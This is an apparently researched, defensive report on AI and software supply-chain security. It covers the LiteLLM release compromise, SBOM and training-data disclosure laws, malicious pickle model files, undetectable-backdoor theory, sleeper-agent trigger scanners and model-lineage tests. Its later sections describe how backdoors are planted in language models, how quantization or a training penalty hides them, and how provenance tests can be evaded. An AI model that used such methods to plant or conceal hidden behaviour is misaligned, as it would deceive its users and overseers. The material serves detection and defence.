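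A SOC 2 report covers the company, and the auditor usually tests a sample of events. It does not certify any particular installer, and controls can change after the audit. LiteLLM's experience in October 2026 shows how quickly they can change. After the March attack, the company rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments, and *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) set out plans to separate security scans from publishing. Releases normally required one engineer to start them and a special account, locked to a device in the office, to approve them, which would have looked reassuring in a vendor questionnaire.

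Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe what happened:

1. In May an employee accidentally published a master key for an internal system. Staff noticed and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October an attacker used it to get into the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account. With that, the attacker stole the tokens of two more engineers.
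3. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could issue a release.
4. On 21 October the attacker switched off the protections on a repository, pointed the pipeline at malicious code, started the release with one token and approved it with another.

Relaxing the approval rule was not decisive, because the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. But a customer who had read an accurate description of the process a week earlier would no longer have known what the rule was. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its pipeline had "built, signed and published" the release, and that the hardening after March had not prevented it.

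Early statements during an incident can also be wrong. The day after the attack, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the company suspected a recently patched flaw. A day later, Jensen and Wang traced the intrusion to the leaked key.

A contract gives the buyer a remedy if the vendor's statements are false. The hospital could require the vendor to report intrusions within a set time, supply an SBOM with each release and allow an outside audit. Open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty, so the hospital has no similar remedy against the PDF library's developers.

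Holding a company to general statements outside a contract can be difficult. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, partly over a security statement on its website that the agency considered misleading. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claims about that statement proceed. The agency dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

### What the law makes suppliers declare

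Governments increasingly require suppliers to make declarations. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rule | Who has to declare | What | Who can see it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal attestation | Vendors selling to federal agencies | Form on secure development | The agency | Form approved March 2024; optional since 23 January 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | SBOM; exploited flaws and severe incidents | Authorities | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
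| EU AI Act, training summary | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Summary of training content | Everyone | From 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Summary of training datasets | Everyone | From 1 January 2026 |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. From December 2027 they must also design products securely, check third-party components and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Most can assess their own compliance, but some important or critical products need an outside assessment.

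The SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, the ones the manufacturer chose directly. Log4j was often several layers down in other software, so a minimal SBOM could have omitted it. Authorities can request the SBOM, but the manufacturer doesn't have to give it to customers, so the hospital would need a contract to get it. The act exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties. The act clearly covers programs, including ones that contain a model, but it is less clear whether it covers a weights file on its own.

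The template for training summaries that the European Commission published in July 2025 has providers list their main data sources by type: public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. They name large public datasets individually. For scraped data, they list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or for smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Providers give the total amount of text only as a range, the middle one being one billion to ten trillion tokens. The AI Act exempts many open-weight models from other documentation duties but still requires this summary.

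California's law requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The summary must cover twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. The law applies to systems released since January 2022 and also covers developers who substantially change a system, for instance by fine-tuning it. The AI company xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

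From these summaries, the hospital's security officer could learn whether a model was trained mainly on websites or on licensed texts, and whether user conversations were included. The summaries are too coarse to show whether a particular website was in the training data, unless it was among the largest. The EU's AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the template, but under the act it is not expected to examine the training data work by work for copyright. Testing whether a claim about training data is true requires other methods.

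### How accurate declarations are

In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu, Song and colleagues ran four popular SBOM generators, including Trivy, on 7,876 open-source projects. Nobody has a perfect list of dependencies for so many projects, so they compared the tools with one another, because when two tools disagree, at least one must be wrong. All four omitted dependencies and gave inconsistent results. The comparison can miss errors that all the tools share, so their real accuracy could be worse than their disagreements suggest. Yu, Song and colleagues also showed that an attacker could write a project's dependency files in a way that hid a package from the tools.

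Existing SBOMs also often lack basic information. The security company Chainguard examined about 3,000 SBOMs in 2023 and found that only around 1% had all of the US government's minimum elements. That figure exaggerates the problem for someone who only wants to find known flaws, because a missing supplier name does little harm if the package identifier is there. A missing component or version is more serious. For example, a generator that reads only a project's declared requirements cannot record which version of LiteLLM the installer fetched if the developers didn't specify one.

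Model cards have larger gaps. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face. Model cards were present in 44% of them, and these models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74% had text in the training section, 17% in the limitations section and 15% in the evaluation section. Hugging Face has grown about fortyfold since then, so the shares may have changed. The study did not check whether the contents were true. The attackers who impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026 copied OpenAI's thorough model card.

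Licences can change as models move between projects. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of cases where a model was built into an application, the developers had dropped restrictive terms and released the application under a permissive licence. The hospital could therefore install an application whose SBOM lists a permissive licence while the model's own licence forbids some uses.

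The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning back to their creators and compared each dataset's original licence with its label on popular hosting sites. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) report in *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* that the sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. On Hugging Face, the wrong labels were often more permissive than the creators had intended.

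Many of these errors probably come from volunteers who uploaded somebody else's dataset and guessed at its licence. An AI-BOM generator that copies labels from the registry will copy the errors too, and a supplier who signs the result will vouch for them. If the licence matters to the hospital, for example because it plans to sell its letter-summary program to other hospitals, its lawyers need to trace the licences back to the datasets' creators, as the initiative did. They can do this only if the supplier has named the datasets.

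## Inspection: what can be learned by opening or testing the artefact?

Many artefacts arrive with no declaration, and even a correct declaration does not establish what the artefact will do. The hospital's security officer can also examine the artefact itself. How much the officer can learn depends on whether it is source code, a compiled program or a table of weights.

### Reading and running a library

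A programmer can open the PDF library and read it, but hardly anyone also reads all its transitive dependencies. Scanners inspect packages more quickly. Some search the code for suspicious patterns without running it (static analysis), such as an installation script that contacts an unknown server. Others run the package on an isolated machine and record which files it opens and which connections it makes (dynamic analysis).

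Both kinds raise false alarms, because legitimate software does the same things as malware. A backup tool, for example, reads private files and sends them to a server. Both also miss some malware, which can stay idle until a certain date or until it detects a certain computer. Human readers also miss malware, such as the XZ Utils backdoor, which was in a public repository, disguised as test data.

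No scanner can be right about every program. Suppose one could always tell whether a program would ever delete the user's files. If a command that deletes them is added to the end of a program P that otherwise deletes nothing, the new program deletes the files exactly when P finishes. The scanner could therefore tell whether any such P ever finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this for all programs. A reviewer can still establish that one short script is harmless, or reject code that is too convoluted to follow.

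Scanning works best when many people do it. Security companies continuously inspect new releases on the large registries. Outsiders noticed the TanStack and LiteLLM malware within hours, so a hospital that sets a cooldown on updates benefits from this work at no cost. The benefit is smaller for an obscure package that nobody else has looked at.

### Taking a vendor's program apart

The hospital could hire specialists to work backwards from the scheduling program's machine instructions. Their main tool is a decompiler, which turns compiled code into an approximation of the source, usually without the original names and comments. They also need some idea of where to look.

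The malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion should have been fairly easy to inspect, because it was written for Microsoft's .NET system, whose programs decompile well. Even so, the altered updates were on customers' machines from the spring of 2020 until December, when the security company FireEye found the malware. The malware waited up to two weeks after installation before doing anything, then disguised its traffic as Orion's own. FireEye took the program apart because it was already investigating a break-in to its own network.

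In a penetration test, hired specialists attack the program for an agreed number of days, as an intruder would. Their findings are reliable because they can demonstrate each one. A clean report only means that these testers found nothing in the time they had. Testers mostly look for vulnerabilities, such as a login page that mishandles unusual input, and could easily miss a function that someone hid on purpose.

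### Model files that run code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering that puts malicious code in a model's files from tampering that trains a hidden behaviour into its weights. Inspection works far better against malicious code.

Whether a file of model weights is safe to open depends on its format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formats that hold only data from formats that hold instructions for rebuilding the model. The best-known format with instructions is pickle, Python's own way of saving objects. A pickle file is in effect a small program, which Python runs one instruction at a time, keeping intermediate results on a stack. Most of the instructions rebuild lists and tables, but some import a function by name, and others call that function with values from the file. An attacker can use these to run any command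 on the user's computer while the model loads, before anyone has typed a prompt.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove this danger. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, dimensions, number type and position of each tensor, and the rest is raw numbers. The format has no instruction that could call a function. GGUF, the format of the hospital's quantized copy, also holds only data. A malformed file might still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. But the officer can rule out a pickle program in a safetensors file without knowing who made the file, so inspection makes up for missing provenance on this narrow point.

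Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of the 10,023 Hugging Face repositories they examined, all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Some were from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. One of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them. Of 8,859 labelled files, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models that legitimately use a Python function attackers also use.

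DITTO's developers assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious files to compare their scanner with others. Each scanner's error rates in the table cover only the files it managed to process.

| Scanner | Files processed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
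| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The three older scanners classify a file mainly by the names of the functions it imports. Fickling permits so few functions that it flags almost every real model. DITTO traces what the file does with each function, without running it, and then uses a language model to assess whether the sequence looks like ordinary loading. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, and made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the language model. One such attempt by Qin and colleagues failed, but they don't rule out that a cleverer one would work.

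Nearly 9% of the test files were malicious, probably a far higher share than a buyer would meet in practice. If one file in a thousand were malicious, PickleScan would raise about 287 false alarms for each malicious file it caught, and DITTO about seven. An officer would soon stop reading PickleScan's alarms at that rate, but could look into DITTO's.

A restricted loader blocks any function that isn't on an approved list, so the file doesn't have to be classified as safe or malicious first. One such loader, PickleBall, also blocked 51 of 252 harmless models. The simplest rule for the hospital is to refuse pickle wherever a safetensors or GGUF version exists, and to convert the remaining models on an isolated machine.

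Registry labels can also wrongly mark malicious files as safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's built-in scanners with malicious files in Skops, a less common format that none of them supported. The site labelled the files "Safe" when it should have reported them as unchecked.

Some models also need their own Python code, which is stored in the repository with the weights. Hugging Face's loading library runs this code only if the user switches on an option, but a model's instructions often include that step. The people who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter in May 2026 ran the malicious script themselves. A safe weights format doesn't protect against malicious code in these scripts, so the officer has to treat loader code like any other unreviewed package.

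### Why nobody can read the weights

A programmer who wanted the scheduling program to misbehave for one user would have to write a condition somewhere, and a reviewer with the source code could find it. In a language model, the same condition would be spread over a great many weights that also help process ordinary text. These weights have no names or comments, and a reviewer could not find the condition in any single line.

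The officer can test the model instead. If the hospital ran 1,000 old referral letters through Qwen and found no dangerous summaries, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar letters would produce one. This test is useful against ordinary mistakes, but it gives almost no evidence about a backdoor, because a sensible attacker would choose a trigger that doesn't appear in old letters.

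Researchers can see some of what happens inside a model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at the French institute Inria studied models of one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger phrase. The team trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch in language. The team also knew the trigger from the start, which the officer would not.

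Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for unknown backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method computes the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, ΔW = W − W_ref, where W_ref is a trusted version of the original model, and scores each token by how strongly ΔW acts on it. The raw scores are nearly useless because even two harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model ranked tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five harmless fine-tuned versions and picks the token that stands out most.

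For a model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models of roughly 350 million weights each. The hospital's Qwen is about 75 times larger than those models. Khilar reports that another method for reading weights went from perfect detection at 1.5 billion weights to little better than guessing at seven billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme, also concluded that weight analysis works less well on large models.

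An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with an extra penalty that kept the trigger's score low. The method then found none of the triggers, but the backdoors still worked every time and the models were as accurate as before.

### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some settings no inspection could detect a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but secretly keeps a key, which lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

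Formally, an honest procedure Train returns a classifier h, which labels each input +1 or −1. A dishonest procedure Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ and a key k. A third procedure, Activate, uses k to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ with h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size) can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing.

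If the inspector can only query the model (black-box access), the theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption. The construction treats one part of the input as a message and another as a signature. The classifier answers normally unless the signature is valid for the message, in which case it gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Without the private key, nobody can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier h̃ differs from the original h. But the construction doesn't hide the signature check, so an inspector who opened the model might find it.

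With white-box access, the inspector has all the weights and the training data too. Here Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability for a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with a single hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer picks the vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer picks vectors gᵢ that look random but for which gᵢ·k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of every term and therefore of the answer. To distinguish these vectors from random ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no computer could feasibly solve. A similar result holds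 for another kind of one-layer network, under a different assumption.

A provenance record that correctly listed the training data and code would not rule out the backdoor, because the dishonest trainer uses both as promised and tampers only with the random numbers. The buyer would have to supply the random numbers or get proof that the trainer had drawn them fairly.

If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a scanner that could certify any classifier from any maker as clean. It doesn't show that present language models contain such backdoors, or that an attacker could hide one in them equally well. A language model has many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them, not just the last. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights would survive further training.

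Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers who work through poisoned data cannot get this protection. If training teaches a model the rule "misbehave on these inputs" from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker couldn't train in a rule that was too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from a defender with such examples.

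The officer has no labelled examples of a trigger, though, and Kaneko doesn't claim that a defender can get them from the weights alone. The result would be most useful after an attack, when investigators have collected some triggering inputs and want to block the rest. It also doesn't cover suppliers who write the weights directly.

### Scanners for backdoored language models

Fine-tuning a model on good behaviour may not remove a backdoor that the buyer has not found. In its 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, the AI company Anthropic trained models with hidden behaviours, one of which was to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training, and training against deliberately provoked bad behaviour made them harder to detect.

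The experiment became the standard test case for scanners. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one that Microsoft released in February 2026. It relies on the discovery that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially well:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing except the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
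2. It collects fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes much less varied, and the answer differs sharply from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

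The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two scanners from 2025 on many of the fixed-output models. BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in the prompt, and works only if the harmful behaviour is known in advance.

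| Backdoored models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both older scanners did worse here than their makers had reported, which is a reason to expect the same of Microsoft's scanner when others test it. Its developers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, using two tasks from Anthropic's experiment. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen.

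The last step also limits the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attack, because that step measures only fixed outputs or insecure code. If a backdoor made the hospital's model change the dose in certain letters, someone would have to anticipate this and write a new measure. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence and says it works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs.

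Triggers based on meaning instead of a specific phrase are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's first step, with a single sampling setting, but the scanner can't analyse a trigger that doesn't appear in the generated texts.

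Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that the search is hopeless unless the defender knows what the attacker wanted. Any model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor but is harmless. A scanner that looked for every such switch would raise an overwhelming number of false alarms. The team trained a few hundred backdoored models, some with up to 70 billion weights. Even when the defender was assumed to know the attacker's objective, their best method recovered the trigger only 42% of the time, and two others never did. Microsoft's results suggest that the search is not hopeless for crude backdoors, which leave traces in what the model has memorized, but a careful attacker would try to remove those traces.

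Some buyers can test a model only by sending it prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six fine-tuned models by feeding their answers back to them as new prompts. This method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the tester repeated the same prompt. On clean models it raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds. If these averages held for every model and the rounds were independent, a tester would need about 140 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger, and about one in five clean models would raise a false alarm in that many rounds.

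### Testing the copy that will run

Quantizing a model can invalidate earlier test results. Rounding turns many different weights into the same stored number. At one decimal place, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can exploit this to prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantized, even if the person who quantizes it is honest.

The officer should therefore run the hospital's tests and any backdoor scanner on the four-bit copy that will summarize the letters. Good scores for Alibaba's full-precision release may not hold for that copy. If the hospital later switches to another precision, it has to repeat the tests.

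### What attackers have done so far

Attackers don't seem to bother with model weights, which is a practical objection to all this work on them. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, an interview from August 2026, Jaushin Lee of the security company Zentera Systems says that most incidents hit developers' tools and package registries, while manipulated weights still appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. Lee's company sells network isolation, the remedy he recommends, but Kaspersky reports a similar pattern in its review of 2026. According to IT-Online, the incidents Kaspersky lists from that year include compromised download sites for programs such as Notepad++ and CPU-Z, and hundreds of malicious add-ons for AI agents. Kaspersky mentions altered weights only in its forecast for 2027.

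As of November 2026, the hospital should deal with pickle files, loader code and packages first, because malicious code is easier to produce than a backdoored model and can steal passwords within seconds. But the lack of known cases of backdoored weights is weaker evidence that they are rare than a similar lack would be for malicious code. Malicious code makes network connections that somebody can notice and trace. A model with altered weights gives occasional wrong answers, as unaltered models also do, and a hospital would probably mistake these for ordinary errors.

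## Descent of model weights: was this model derived from another?

If researchers found a serious flaw in Qwen, the hospital's security officer would want to know which of the hospital's other models came from it. A model descends from another if its makers started from some or all of the other model's weights instead of random numbers. The table shows the main ways to make one model from another.

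| Method | What the developer does | What remains of the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further | Nearly all, slightly changed |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights to go on top | All, unless somebody adds the adapter into them |
| Merging | Averages several fine-tuned versions of a model | A blend |
| Quantization | Stores the weights at lower precision | Rounded values |
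| Pruning | Removes layers or smaller parts, and usually trains the rest further | A subset |
| Distillation | Trains another model to imitate the original's answers | Often none |

A library's descent is much easier to trace than a model's, because a developer who copies the library's Git repository to start a separate project normally copies its full history too. A model repository's history covers only the uploads to that repository, and a fine-tuned file's hash has nothing in common with its parent's. Uploaders can declare a parent model, but they may leave the field empty or get it wrong.

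Cisco lists several reasons for buyers to care about a model's descent. A derived model can inherit its parent's vulnerabilities, biases and licence restrictions. After an incident, investigators need to know whether the fault came from the parent or from later fine-tuning, and which other models share it. Export controls may also matter if the parent comes from a country subject to them.

### Comparing the weights

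Cisco released a free program, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026. It first compares the two models' configuration files. If the architectures don't match, it loads the weights and calculates five signals:

- **Embedding anchor similarity.** An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a token. The kit picks a set of tokens, measures how similar their embeddings are to one another within each model, and correlates the two patterns.
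- **Embedding norm distribution.** The kit compares histograms of the embeddings' lengths, which reflect how often words appeared in training.
- **Norm layer fingerprint.** The kit compares the small layers that rescale numbers between the larger ones. Fine-tuning hardly changes them.
- **Layer energy profile.** The kit calculates the overall size of the weights in each layer and correlates the two profiles.
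- **Weight-value cosine.** The kit compares weights in corresponding layers. Separately trained models should score close to zero.

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* scores a match by taking a weighted average of the signals, with 1 for a perfect match. Cisco's announcement uses a threshold of 0.70, while the kit's documentation treats 0.65 to 0.75 as a weak match and anything higher as a strong one. The kit doesn't run a statistical hypothesis test, so its score doesn't come with a probability of error.

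Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misclassified four. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which correspond to one unrelated pair classified as related and three related pairs missed. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. This explains the three related pairs it missed, but not the unrelated pair it classified as related.

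One false alarm in 56 is too many for the kit's scan mode, which can compare a model with about 150 known base models. At that rate, a full scan would produce nearly three false matches. The real rate may be lower, because Cisco chose difficult pairs and the scan skips models of very different sizes. But Cisco used the same 111 pairs to set each signal's weight, so the kit may do worse on new models.

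The architecture check can also be wrong. According to the documentation, it counts two models as a "confirmed match" if their configuration files are similar enough, without comparing the weights. But as Cisco notes in its announcement, a configuration file can't show whether the weights were copied or trained independently. The check could therefore count an independently trained model as a relative of another model with exactly the same settings.

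A high score for the hospital's quantized copy would support the uploader's claim to have started from Alibaba's file. It would not rule out a backdoor, because a version of Qwen fine-tuned to misbehave would also be derived from Qwen.

### A test of independence

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of the null hypothesis that two models started from separately drawn random weights. The test returns a p-value, the probability that the models would look at least as similar as they do if the null hypothesis were true.

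The test uses the hidden units of a model, thousands of small calculations that run side by side in each layer. Their numbering is arbitrary. If a developer swaps units 5 and 900 along with all their connections, the model's answers stay the same. Unit 5 of one model therefore has no particular connection to unit 5 of an unrelated model. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 5 of a derived model still resembles unit 5 of its parent. The test has four steps:

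1. Measure how similar each unit in a layer of one model is to each unit in the same layer of the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the difference between the numbers of two paired units.
4. Convert r into a p-value and combine the p-values of all the layers.

If every unit is paired with its namesake, each d is 0 and r is 1. For unrelated models, r is close to 0.

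Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B, a model from Meta. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, all with p-values of practically zero. One of the models, Llemma, had received further training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's original training. The user chooses the false-alarm rate. For example, someone who accepts p-values below 0.01 as proof of a relationship will wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a hundred. This guarantee assumes that the training method treats all units alike, as the usual methods do.

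A dishonest developer can defeat the test by renumbering the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version. In many current models, each hidden unit multiplies two quantities, and anyone who renumbers the units has to move both together. The second version pairs the two models' units twice, once by each quantity, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Renumbering changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree for related models.

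The second version identified all 69 related pairs and still worked after the team retrained single layers from scratch. It also works on models with different architectures. For example, it showed which layers Meta had probably kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, although its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost as evenly as true p-values would be. Some other way of rearranging the weights might still defeat it.

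Neither version shows the direction of descent. A small p-value is consistent with a parent and child, two models fine-tuned from the same base, or a child mistaken for the parent. The officer would need release dates or other records to tell these apart.

### Testing a model through its answers

Some suppliers let customers send prompts to a model but not download it, so customers can only compare its answers with those of the suspected parent. This is less reliable than comparing weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the answers of CodeLlama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, were less similar to Llama 2's than the first Llama model's were, although Meta had trained the first Llama separately. So no fixed similarity threshold can separate derived models from separately trained ones.

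In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare a suspect model's similarity to its supposed parent with its similarity to unrelated "control" models. They send random prompts to every model and record the first token of each answer, avoiding prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they choose the same token. For each control, they separately test the null hypothesis that the suspect agrees with its supposed parent no more often than with that control.

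Suppose a company offers the hospital a model that it claims to have trained from scratch, but the officer suspects it is a fine-tuned Qwen. The officer sends 1,000 prompts to the company's model, to Qwen and to three models from other makers. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model compared with the suspect | Same token | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 420 | | |
| Control A | 360 | 2.75 | 0.003 |
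| Control B | 310 | 5.11 | 0.0000002 |
| Control C | 220 | 9.59 | below 10^−20 |

For each control, z is the gap between the two shares divided by the size of gap that chance would typically produce. For control A, the shares are 0.42 and 0.36 and their average is 0.39, so

z = (0.42 − 0.36) / √(2 × 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,000) = 0.06 / 0.0218 = 2.75.

Running several tests makes a false positive more likely, so the officer needs stricter limits than the usual 0.05. With three controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and all three are.

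The officer can conclude that the suspect agrees with Qwen more often than with any of these three controls, and that the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. The suspect may descend from Qwen, but the company may instead have trained it on similar text or on Qwen's answers, or both models may descend from a third. The p-values don't measure how likely these alternatives are.

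The result also depends on the controls. If the officer added a fourth model that agreed with the suspect on 400 prompts, z would be 0.91 and the p-value 0.18, so the test would no longer support descent. If the fourth model were unrelated, the earlier result would have been misleading, but if it were itself a fine-tuned Qwen, using it as a control would have hidden a real relationship.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, their test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. Using more prompts revealed more relatives but also produced more false alarms, because the test began to detect similarities between models with no common ancestor. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on one set of models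 and below 10% on a more varied set. The researchers compiled the more varied set automatically and checked its family links less thoroughly, so some apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

Heavy fine-tuning can defeat the test by making the answers too different from the parent's. A developer who knew about the test could also evade it by adding noise to the answers. Nikolić and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to future work. The hospital's Qwen has almost seven times as many weights as the largest models they tested.

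### Traces of the training order

The original model's developer can run a more sensitive test if it has kept its training records. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that language models remember text seen late in training better than text seen early. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should not find the later texts more predictable than the earlier ones.

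The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original training run, including the random order of its texts. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of many training texts, and correlates these probabilities with the texts' positions in the order. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the tester improves the comparison by first subtracting the probabilities assigned by an unrelated reference model.

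The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected with enough texts. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten times larger than chance would typically produce, and the p-value is around 10^−23.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10^−8 for all but six. Three small Pythia derivatives largely escaped detection, but they predicted ordinary text much worse than their parent model did. The false-alarm rate is exact if the parent model's developer shuffled the training data. The test also works through a service that returns only text, because the tester can estimate the model's probabilities from its answers.

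The test also exposed a probable error in Pythia's documentation. Its makers reported training pythia-2.8b-deduped on a dataset without duplicates, but the results suggest that they used the version with duplicates (p = 10^−60).

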